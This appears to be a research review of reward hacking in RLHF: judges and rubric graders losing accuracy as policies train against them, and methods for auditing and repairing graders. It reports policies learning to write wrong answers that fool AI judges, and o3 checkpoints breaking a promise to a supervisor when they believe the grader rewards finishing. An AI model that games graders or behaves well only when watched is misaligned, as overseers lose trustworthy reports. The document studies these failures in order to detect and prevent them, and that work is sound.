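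A toy problem in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a grader losing accuracy as a policy trains against it. The policy picks points on a plane, and a tiny reward model learns from comparisons of points that the starting policy picked. The reward model ranks pairs of such points accurately. As training moves the policy to other parts of the plane, the rankings get worse, and the policy's true reward rises and then falls. The reward model and the true reward function stay fixed during this training, so the rankings get worse only because the policy picks different points.

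The suggested remedy reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write than the starting policy was. With another reward model standing in for people, this raised a summarization policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% without new labels. The method also penalizes the policy for moving away from a more recent version of itself, and this change seems to account for much of the improvement. In a single-run comparison, it alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

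More labels also delay the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much quality a policy can gain from a reward model trained on *M* comparisons if its KL divergence may not exceed *K*:

largest possible gain ∝ √min(*K*, log *M*), roughly

Once *K* reaches about log *M*, moving further brings no more gain and risks over-optimization. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M* but raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula fitted closely (R² of 97% to 99%) in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the stand-in. These experiments used simpler methods than reinforcement learning, such as choosing the highest-scoring of many answers.

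### Judges on math problems with known answers

An LLM judge that works from a prompt might seem safer because it hasn't learned from the starting policy's answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers. Wang designed the study, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Wang's direction. The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems before reinforcement learning. They were trained against eight judges from four model families, in 12 combinations of judge and policy.

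Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but not the known answer, and had to say whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". To measure false positives, Wang also gave each judge a pass mark, set so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers before training. The judges and pass marks then stayed fixed. This is how seven judges fared against the smaller policy:

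| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Steps to lose 30% of specificity | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 49 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 23 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 17 | 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% | 17 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 19 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 14 | 9% |
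| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% | 13 | 2% |

At only 64 answers per step, Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 30% of its specificity after about 900 answers and Qwen2.5 7B after about 3,200. Within each family, the larger judge held up better. Yet three judges that accepted 27% or 28% of wrong answers at the start accepted 76% to 89% by the end, so an audit before training would have been only a rough guide to how much they would worsen. Across all 12 combinations, judges that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones before training tended to lose less specificity (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

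The policies had learned to write wrong answers that looked right. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and Qwen2.5 7B still gave the answer a high score. Wang and an AI agent read 220 wrong answers that the judges had accepted. Most were fluent solutions with a wrong plan (127) or an arithmetic slip (54), and they were generally no longer than the wrong answers that the judges rejected.

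Wang tested whether the judges had lost specificity only because the policies had begun to fail on different problems, where mistakes are harder to spot. On 324 problems that both policies had always got wrong before training, the judges lost about as much specificity as they did overall, so the answers themselves must have become more convincing.

A correction based on the old error rates would be wrong by this point. Suppose that Qwen2.5 7B still accepts 80% of right answers late in training, and that 33% of the answers are right. With a false positive rate of 47%, it would accept 58% of all answers. A Rogan-Gladen correction that uses the original false positive rate of 16% would then estimate that 65% of the answers are right, about twice the true share.

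#### Did the policies improve at all?

None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy on the held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points at any checkpoint, and gains that small could be due to chance. Accuracy fell substantially when policies were trained against the weaker judges, but the judges' scores did not reflect the drop. For example, Qwen2.5 3B accepted 57% of the smaller policy's held-out answers before training and 91% at step 150, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

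Accuracy on the training problems could also have misled a developer, because it rose at first in 11 of the 12 combinations. During training, the policy picks each word partly at random so it tries different answers, but in the held-out test it always picks the most likely word. After 50 steps against Qwen2.5 3B, the larger policy's accuracy had risen 23 points with partly random picks but had changed by only 3.5 points with the most likely words, within the margin of error. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already preferred.

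To test whether the judges caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with the known answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so a better grader would have helped it. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so it might not have improved even with a perfect grader, and its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. Its falls in accuracy can be, because with the known answers as the reward it still solved 32% of the held-out problems at step 150, compared with 2% to 25% when trained against the five weakest judges.

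Comparing solutions with known answers can also produce wrong labels, because the program that picked out each solution's final answer sometimes chose the wrong number. Wang and the AI agent read 300 answers that the program had marked wrong and the judges had accepted, and found that 17 (5.7%) were right. Twelve of these came from the 50 they read for the larger policy and Qwen2.5 7B, so that combination's false positive rate of 54% is somewhat too high. Correcting for such errors changed the results for the other combinations very little.

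The policies and judges were tiny by current standards. The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, no penalty kept the policies near their starting points, and each combination had only two to four runs. The step counts are therefore weak evidence of how long a large judge would stay accurate in a real training run.

#### A larger policy and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran a similar test at Google DeepMind with much more capable models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems were like those in a difficult American high-school contest, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more.

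Here the judge was a useful grader at first. The policy's accuracy rose to 72.6%, compared with a peak of 77.3% for a policy trained on the known answers. The policy's accuracy then fell while the judge's scores kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the correct answers. This is the kind of over-optimization Gao and colleagues described, whereas most of Wang's policies never improved at all. A still weaker judge lost accuracy faster. Without known answers, a developer couldn't have told when the policy's accuracy peaked.

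The researchers then added a critic, using the same model as the policy, to try to convince the judge that each solution was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's peak rose to 74.7%. In early trials the critic had exploited the judge by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words.

Kenton and colleagues' judge was weaker than its policy. For judges at least as large as the policy, Wang's results don't support the theory that the gap between the two determines how quickly the judge loses accuracy. Wang's 3-billion-parameter judge was about six times as large as the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge was about five times as large as the larger policy. If the gap determined the speed, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion judge, but it lost 30% of its specificity 2.6 times as fast. The judge's own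 accuracy may matter more, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations.

#### Would a second judge notice?

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether answers written to pass one judge would fail with another, using the same grade-school problems and their known answers as the reference. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters judged its own answers and was trained on those verdicts. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without much reasoning.

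The share of wrong answers that the original model accepted rose from 65% to 91%. It also rose for judges that had played no part in the training, from 48% to 57% for a Llama model, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen3 model. Even a panel that passed an answer only if the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it passed 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. In Wang's experiments, the effect carried over less to other judges. Wrong answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge were hardly more likely than usual to fool a Llama judge, although those that had fooled the stronger Qwen judges were somewhat more likely to.

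Zhou also shows why the problem can be hard to see in a policy that is usually right. The pass rate can't exceed 100%, so if a policy's accuracy is 84%, its pass rate can be at most 16 points too high. When the policy reasoned normally and reached about that accuracy, its pass rate after training was only 9 points too high, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Making the judge settle on its own answer before it used the policy's helped most. In one comparison, a judge told only to recompute the answer accepted 72% of wrong answers, while one that had to commit to an answer first accepted 1%.

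### Rubric graders

Most open-ended questions have no known answer, so researchers studying rubric graders need another reference to compare them against. At Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In medicine and science, each panel member agreed with human graders about as well as human graders had agreed with one another in earlier work. In each field, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

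Before training, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. It wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the scientific ones. The paper calls these figures false positive rates, but they are shares of all criteria, so the grader must have credited a higher share of the unmet ones.

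#### The exploitation rate

To see what the policy was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They picked out the criteria that the training grader credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one, and asked what share of these the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

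If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 39 of them, the exploitation rate is 39%. A criterion that even one member accepts doesn't count as exploited, so the measure is conservative.

| Field | Grader | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
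| Science | Strong | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

The 65% rate applies only to newly credited criteria, not to all the grader's credits. Some criteria are newly credited only because the grader is inconsistent, which is probably common with a weak grader. This may be why the rate was already 39% at the first comparison. The rate can also rise because the policy runs out of real improvements, even if it finds no new ways to mislead the grader. The panel's score did level off during training with the weak grader.

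Other evidence suggests that the policy really got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained against the weak grader scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained against the strong grader was still improving at the last checkpoint. Larger policies also exploited the weak grader. With 14 billion or 32 billion parameters, their exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each setting had only one training run, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between runs.

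#### Three recurring mistakes

The four main runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into three types. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to recommend a particular antibiotic and state the dose:

- The grader accepts part of what the criterion requires, for instance the antibiotic without the dose (36.0% of cases).
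- It credits something the answer never states, perhaps because a doctor could infer the dose from the rest (34.6%).
- It accepts something close to what the criterion requires, such as a related drug or a general discussion of antibiotics (29.4%).

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. Developers could therefore write test cases for each type before training begins. These cases would cover only mistakes in applying the rubric, since even a perfect grader can't make up for a rubric that omits something important.

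#### A warning sign that needs no labels

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the policy itself, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy the rubric and had it write 10 answers to each question. They then measured how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

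gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it. If the policy is instead learning tricks that raise the grader's score, the gap should stop closing.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap peaked in mid-training and then levelled off or fell, while the grader's own score kept rising almost to the end. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. This timing is better evidence than the correlations, because high correlations are easier to get when both measures rise for most of a run. A peak that close would be enough for a developer to tell that a run of several hundred steps had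 gone on too long, but not to pick the best checkpoint. The developer would still have to read answers to find out what had gone wrong.

### Similar agreement, different policies

Mahmoud and colleagues compared graders that differed a good deal in initial accuracy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found large differences even between judges with similar accuracy. They used gpt-oss-120b instead of human labellers to score answers to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to give the same scores. Some judges gave a score directly and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

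The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before policy training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha on 738 examples:

| Judge | Agreement | Policy's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, scores directly with a rubric | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasons, trained by reinforcement learning only | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasons, first trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
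| 8B, reasons, first trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |

Agreement didn't predict these outcomes. The third and fourth judges had almost identical agreement, but policies trained against one over-optimized, while policies trained against the other seemed to keep improving. The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. Training scores didn't predict the outcomes either, because nearly all the policies eventually got close to the top score from their own judge. Among judges that scored directly, larger ones led to a higher peak and a later decline, but none prevented the decline, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

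The two successes in the table were largely not real. When the researchers read 100 answers from one of the highest-scoring policies, they found that it had learned to mislead AI judges instead of doing what users asked, and that it used the same approach every time. The policy's score had improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then risen sharply, probably when the policy discovered this approach. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against such answers, but it still gave them high scores.

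The answers also misled GPT-4.1, which judged the Arena Hard v2 benchmark and had played no part in the training. The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

Liu and colleagues' stand-in gold judge became unreliable even though no policy trained against it directly. The smaller judges had learned to imitate its reasoning, so they had probably picked up some of its blind spots. Policies that exploited those blind spots scored highly with both judges. A falling stand-in score is good evidence that the training grader has failed, because the two now disagree, but a rising score is weaker evidence of success, especially if the training grader learned from the stand-in. Reading even a few dozen answers from the final checkpoint would have exposed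 this policy.

A single check may also give no warning of a sudden jump like this one. An audit at step 700 would have found few of the misleading answers that later dominated, and Kenton and colleagues' judge likewise looked useful until the policy passed its peak.

### Policies that side with the grader

A policy can exploit a grader's mistakes without knowing that a grader exists. More capable models may also form beliefs about what the grader rewards and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A post about the same study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes it from reward hacking, its term for a particular way of getting undeserved reward. A model that skips every difficult software test out of habit is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking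 if it never considers how its work will be graded.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped the preferences of the grader and the leaders. The copies then took a coding test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. This experiment needs no gold labels because it measures how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

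| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The checkpoints also sided with the grader more as training went on in 14 coding tests with harmless choices, such as which of two programming styles to use, though the strength of the trend varied by test. The results changed much less when the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders.

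These experiments suggest that training can give a policy a general tendency to look for what its grader rewards, which it could apply to faults it hasn't met before. Højmark and colleagues add that a reward-seeking model may do well on safety tests because it expects good behaviour to be rewarded there, but behave differently where it expects no grading. The experiments don't measure how accurate any grader was.

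## How are audits repeated, and what happens when one fails?

An audit done before training can be badly out of date within a few hundred steps, so developers need to repeat it as training goes on. They can have the grader rescore an anchor set, which is a fixed gold sample, to see whether its verdicts have changed. They can also have people label an on-policy sample, which contains answers the current policy has just written, to see whether the policy has moved to answers that the grader misjudges. Developers need both checks, because an unchanged grader can pass every anchor check while its verdicts on the policy's new answers get steadily worse.

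### Anchor sets and on-policy samples

Suppose an anchor set has 200 answers, and the grader agreed with people on 170 of them before training. If the grader later agrees with people on only 150, the grader must have changed, because the answers and human labels stay the same. The check requires no new human labels, so a developer can run it often.

For the same reason, an anchor set can't detect a policy that has learned to mislead the grader. In Wang's math experiments, for example, the judges never changed, but by the end of training they accepted far more of the policies' wrong answers. They would have given the same verdicts at every check on an anchor set made from the policies' original answers.

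An on-policy sample would have exposed the problem but not its cause. If agreement with people falls from 85% to 75%, either the grader or the policy may have changed. On-policy results also vary more, because each sample contains different answers. With 200 answers in each sample, that 10-point fall has a margin of error of about ±8 points. An anchor set contains the same answers every time, so differences between samples don't affect the comparison.

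A grader's own inconsistency affects the results of a repeated audit. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that when two versions of Claude Sonnet judged the same Arena-Hard items again, one changed its verdict on about 5% of them and the other on about 15%. At those rates, an unchanged grader would change 10 to 29 verdicts on 200 anchors. A developer should therefore have the grader judge the anchors several times at the start, to learn how much its verdicts normally vary.

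Anchor labels can also go out of date. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines about 1.8 million blind votes on chatbot answers and finds that people's standards rose, even for model versions that had not changed. If people would now fail some anchors they once passed, a stable audit result shows only that the grader still matches the old standard.

### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

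A conventional statistical test with a 5% threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time if a developer runs it once. Running it again after each new label raises that risk. Twenty independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Tests repeated after each new label share most of their data, so the risk grows more slowly, but it keeps growing for as long as the testing continues. A developer who planned 20 tests could keep the overall risk to 5% or less by using a threshold of 0.25% for each one, but that would make real changes harder to detect and wouldn't cover a twenty-first test.

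Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with the judge regrading one anchor after every five items. Each time a new anchor score arrived, a rolling z-test compared the judge's recent anchor scores with its original ones, for up to 240 tests per stream. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In another set of 60 runs, Li changed the judge after 300 items, and the test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of them.

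### Li's method for finding the cause of an alarm

Li's method allows a test after every anchor without this build-up of false alarms. It is meant for monitoring a finished product. A strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Li's experiments, scores a sample of the product's answers, and the system raises an alarm if the scores fall. A fall could mean that the product has become worse or that the judge has become stricter, so Li adds an anchor set with human labels to tell which. The main experiments use HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness.

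#### The gap statistic

Each time the judge grades an anchor, the method computes, for each quality,

gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

Both scores and the gap run from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the human rater agree exactly, and a lower gap means the judge is stricter than the rater. The baseline is the judge's average gap over the whole anchor set before monitoring begins. Only a change from the baseline counts, so a judge that has always been a little lenient doesn't cause an alarm.

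#### The betting process

The method then places imaginary bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1, draws an anchor at random and bets that the gap will be below the baseline:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (baseline − gap)]

Here λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier gaps. A second process bets that the gap will be above the baseline. If the judge hasn't changed, the gap equals the baseline on average, so the expected multiplier is 1 and neither process tends to gain. A cap on λ keeps the wealth from becoming negative.

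If the baseline is 0.5 and the judge becomes stricter by 0.25 on every anchor, the gap falls to 0.375. With a λ of 1, each anchor then multiplies the wealth by 1.125, so the wealth reaches 3.2 after 10 anchors and 111 after 40. Larger bets make it grow faster. When Li simulated a shift of this size with some added noise, the alarm typically came 120 items (24 anchors) after the change.

#### The alarm threshold

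A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. This is an example of Ville's inequality (1939). Because the limit covers the whole game, a developer can check the wealth after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm above 1 in 100.

Li runs ten processes, one in each direction for each of the five qualities, and accepts a total false-alarm risk of 10%. Each process therefore gets a risk of 1% and a threshold of 100:

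threshold = 2 × number of qualities / total false-alarm risk

In practice, the anchors raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 streams without a change.

#### The attribution rule

A similar betting process watches for a fall in the product's scores. The rule compares the times of the two alarms, using a guard window of *W* items:

| Anchor alarm | Product alarm | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nothing has changed |
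| At most *W* items after the product alarm, or before it | Yes | The judge has changed |
| Yes | None | The judge has changed |
| None, or more than *W* items after the product alarm | Yes | The product has changed |

A change in the product can't affect the anchors, but a stricter judge can set off the product alarm. The method therefore has to grade anchors often enough to detect the judge's change in time. In simulations where only the judge changed, Li's rule never attributed the change to the product when it had 200 anchors and graded one every 5 items. With 50 anchors, one graded every 20 items, it did so in 48 of 60 runs.

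#### Results with real changes to the judge

Li tested the method on a real version change, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07. The method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 items, or 100 anchors. Another comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of 97%, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. On a second dataset, of human-rated summaries, the method detected the same change in 50 of 60 runs. The Page-Hinkley test, a standard alternative, had a false alarm rate of 8% on HelpSteer2 but detected the version change in only 8% of runs.

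The version change was an easy test of attribution because the new judge was more lenient and the product alarm responds only to falling scores, so the rule was unlikely to attribute the change to the product. Li therefore also tested the rule by giving the original judge a stricter prompt, which lowered scores. With a guard window of 300 items, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly to the product in the other ten. With a window of 50, it was correct in 91 runs. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, it was correct in all 120 runs with the 300-item window.

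In half of these runs, the product had also become worse. Li still counts "the judge has changed" as the correct conclusion, because nobody can trust the product alarm until the judge is fixed. A developer who takes that conclusion to mean the product is fine could miss a real fault.

#### Changes confined to one topic

Li's product monitor tracks each topic separately. In one test, answers became mildly worse in a single topic. The monitor detected the change whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, while a monitor that pooled all the topics never did. The test used the strong judge as its reference.

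Averaging across topics can obscure a large fall in one of them. If quality falls by 20 points in one of six equal topics, the overall average falls by only 3.3 points, and Li's monitor is set to ignore falls of less than 5 points. The anchor process also pools its topics, so it could miss a change in how the judge grades only code, for example.

#### What the method needs for use in training

Li's method would not detect a policy that had learned to mislead an unchanged grader. The grader's scores would rise, so the product alarm wouldn't trigger, and the anchor scores would stay the same, so the rule would indicate no change.

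A developer could cover this case by collecting human labels on fresh answers from the policy and running the same betting process on the gap between those labels and the grader's scores. The baseline would come from a sample of the first policy's answers instead of a fixed set, so it would have random error. The limit on false alarms would hold only approximately unless the developer accounted for that error.

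### When the grader has changed

An anchor alarm doesn't show how to respond to the change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found three kinds of change that call for different responses. They used old and new versions of three open models to score machine-learning research proposals based on conference submissions whose flaws human reviewers had identified. The table lists their recommended responses. The last column is inferred from how GRPO works, since they didn't train any policies.

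| Change in scores | Example | Recommended response | Likely effect on GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most scores move by a similar amount | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Convert scores to a common scale | Small, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean |
| The order of the answers changes | Gemma 3 to 4 | Grade everything again, or keep the old version | The policy learns to write different answers |
| Most answers get the same score | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Don't use the new version | The policy learns little or nothing |

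The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote different reasons for each, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. The fault arose when it turned its assessment into a number. An average score would hide the identical scores. The scores didn't collapse when the same model reviewed code, so an anchor set has to come from the task the grader will perform.

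Zhang and Yang propose a check that uses 48 anchors and about 200 calls to the judge. The developer first looks for signs of collapse: more than half of the scores share one value, or sound and flawed anchors score nearly the same. The developer then checks whether the old and new versions of the judge order the anchors less consistently than one version does when it grades them twice. If neither problem appears but the versions differ on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions, converting the scores should be enough. Zhang and Yang later applied this rule to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which met the conditions for conversion. On a larger set of proposals, a conversion fitted to the anchors reduced the share of differing decisions from 33% to 19%.

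Hand-picked anchors can exaggerate a change. The new Gemma was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors, half of which were chosen to be sound or flawed. On a wider set of proposals the difference was 0.11, which could be due to chance. An alarm from such anchors is a good reason to grade a random sample with both versions before deciding how serious the change is.

Newer versions of a model aren't reliably better graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that agreement with reference scores changed in four of five version updates. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) likewise found no consistent improvement when models judged how relevant documents were to a search.

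### On-policy checks during training

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) made fresh labels part of training. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. In each case, the grader was the model the policy started from. The "expert" was a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The results therefore show how to use fewer labels from a stronger model, and human experts may be less consistent than that model.

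When they updated the grader through its prompt, their procedure was:

1. The policy writes fresh answers, and the expert criticizes each one and scores it from 0 to 100.
2. A strong model turns ten of these critiques into a rubric for the grader. It writes 10 or 20 rubrics this way, and the researchers keep the three whose scores best match the expert's.
3. The policy trains for 50 steps against the average score from the three rubrics.
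4. The expert scores about 100 new answers from the policy.
5. If the average expert score has fallen by a standard deviation or more since the last checkpoint, training stops and the process returns to step 1. Otherwise, the policy trains for another 50 steps.

Step 4 measures only whether the policy is improving, which takes fewer labels than measuring the grader's errors. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 labels to measure clearly how well the grader's scores correlated with the expert's. In later rounds, the correlation sometimes stayed positive even while the policy got worse.

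An audit of 100 labels can still miss a moderate fall in the expert's average score. If the expert's scores for different answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two averages of 100 answers has a margin of error of about ±4 points. In the story task, the prompt-based method improved the policy by only about 14 points in total, so an undetected fall of 4 points would matter. False alarms are a smaller worry here than in product monitoring, because an unnecessary stop uses up some labels, whereas Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to reverse.

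#### Performance and labels

They measured success against a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 labels. A recovery of 0% means no improvement over the starting policy, and 100% means as much improvement as direct training gave.

| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, never updated | 8% | 39% |
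| Updated prompts | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer labels | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer labels |
| Fine-tuned on fewer labels | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer labels | 100%, with 10 times fewer labels |
| Fine-tuned on more labels | 100%, with 3 times fewer labels | 100% |

Updating the prompt for the story task took about 3,000 expert labels over four rounds, most of them used to check for over-optimization and choose between graders. Writing a rubric required only 10 labelled answers, but comparing the candidates used 800. Performance hardly improved after the first update. For the research plans, the updated prompts did no better than the original.

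Ye and Benton found that targeted sampling produced graders that matched the expert no better than random sampling did. They tried selecting the answers on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, and those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. Agreement with the expert differed more between two prompts written from the same answers than between the averages for the sampling methods. The test was narrow, since each prompt used only a handful of answers from a pool of about 100, but it gives no reason to expect much from targeted sampling here.

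Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's critiques worked much better. These graders resisted over-optimization well enough that the researchers updated them on a fixed schedule, every 250 to 800 steps, instead of waiting for a failed check. A grader trained only on critiques did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores, but a grader trained only on scores led to over-optimization within 200 steps in every round, even with as many labels as the most expensive version.

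Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. But the gap between updating a prompt and fine-tuning is large enough to take seriously.

At the other extreme, developers can update a reward model after every batch. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a system that does this. For each of the 64 prompts in a batch, the policy writes 16 answers and the system asks for a preference between two of them. It then updates the reward model, and after that the policy. Over 50 batches this uses 3,200 preferences, compared with the 100 labels that Ye and Benton used for a check every 50 steps. The preferences came from a simulator, and few developers could collect human preferences that quickly.

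### Repairing the grader

If the grader is at fault, the developer can rewrite its prompt, fine-tune it or replace it with a stronger one. Rewriting the prompt takes the least work, but it can replace one kind of mistake with another. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) tried to repair a GPT-4o-mini judge that checked AI-written database queries. Its verdicts helped to select data for training other models. Two of the researchers had labelled 234 queries, most of which the judge had rejected, and their labels served as the gold standard.

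On this set, the judge rejected 77% of the good queries and accepted 14% of the bad ones. With each of four new prompts, it rejected only 4% to 11% of the good queries but accepted 58% to 74% of the bad ones. The best prompt raised kappa from 0.04 to 0.37, but the judge still accepted 60% of the bad queries, which would be a serious problem in training.

That prompt worked by removing the cause of the judge's most common mistake. The judge had received a preview of each query's results and rejected queries because the results contained customer grades that it classified as invalid. Without the preview, it corrected 93 of 98 such mistakes. The rest of the problem seems to have come from the model itself. A stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reached a kappa of 0.72 with the original prompt. On a random sample of 200 queries, its kappa was 0.94, compared with 0.42 for the old judge.

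Keeping the weak judge as a second opinion, so that a query failed only if both judges rejected it, lowered kappa from 0.63 for GPT-5.4-mini alone to 0.57. GPT-5.4-mini was right in 142 of the 154 cases where the two disagreed. Liu and colleagues got better results with three strong judges. They accepted the verdict when all three agreed, which happened on 90% of queries, and sent the rest to people.

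#### Repairs that break cases that worked

A repair can also fail when the answers change again. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that repeatedly rewrites a judge's prompt as human ratings arrive. The judge rated conversations between customers and shopping chatbots on a scale from 1 to 5. Each run had 500 conversation turns, and after turn 214 the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad ones but kept the same judge model.

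Before the change, one method that rewrote the rubric had reduced the judge's average error by 58% compared with the original prompt. Immediately after the change, the error was 12% higher than with the original prompt, probably because the rubric had become too specialized to the earlier conversations. After two more updates, the error was 25% lower than with the original prompt. Most of the other methods also got worse after the change and then partly recovered.

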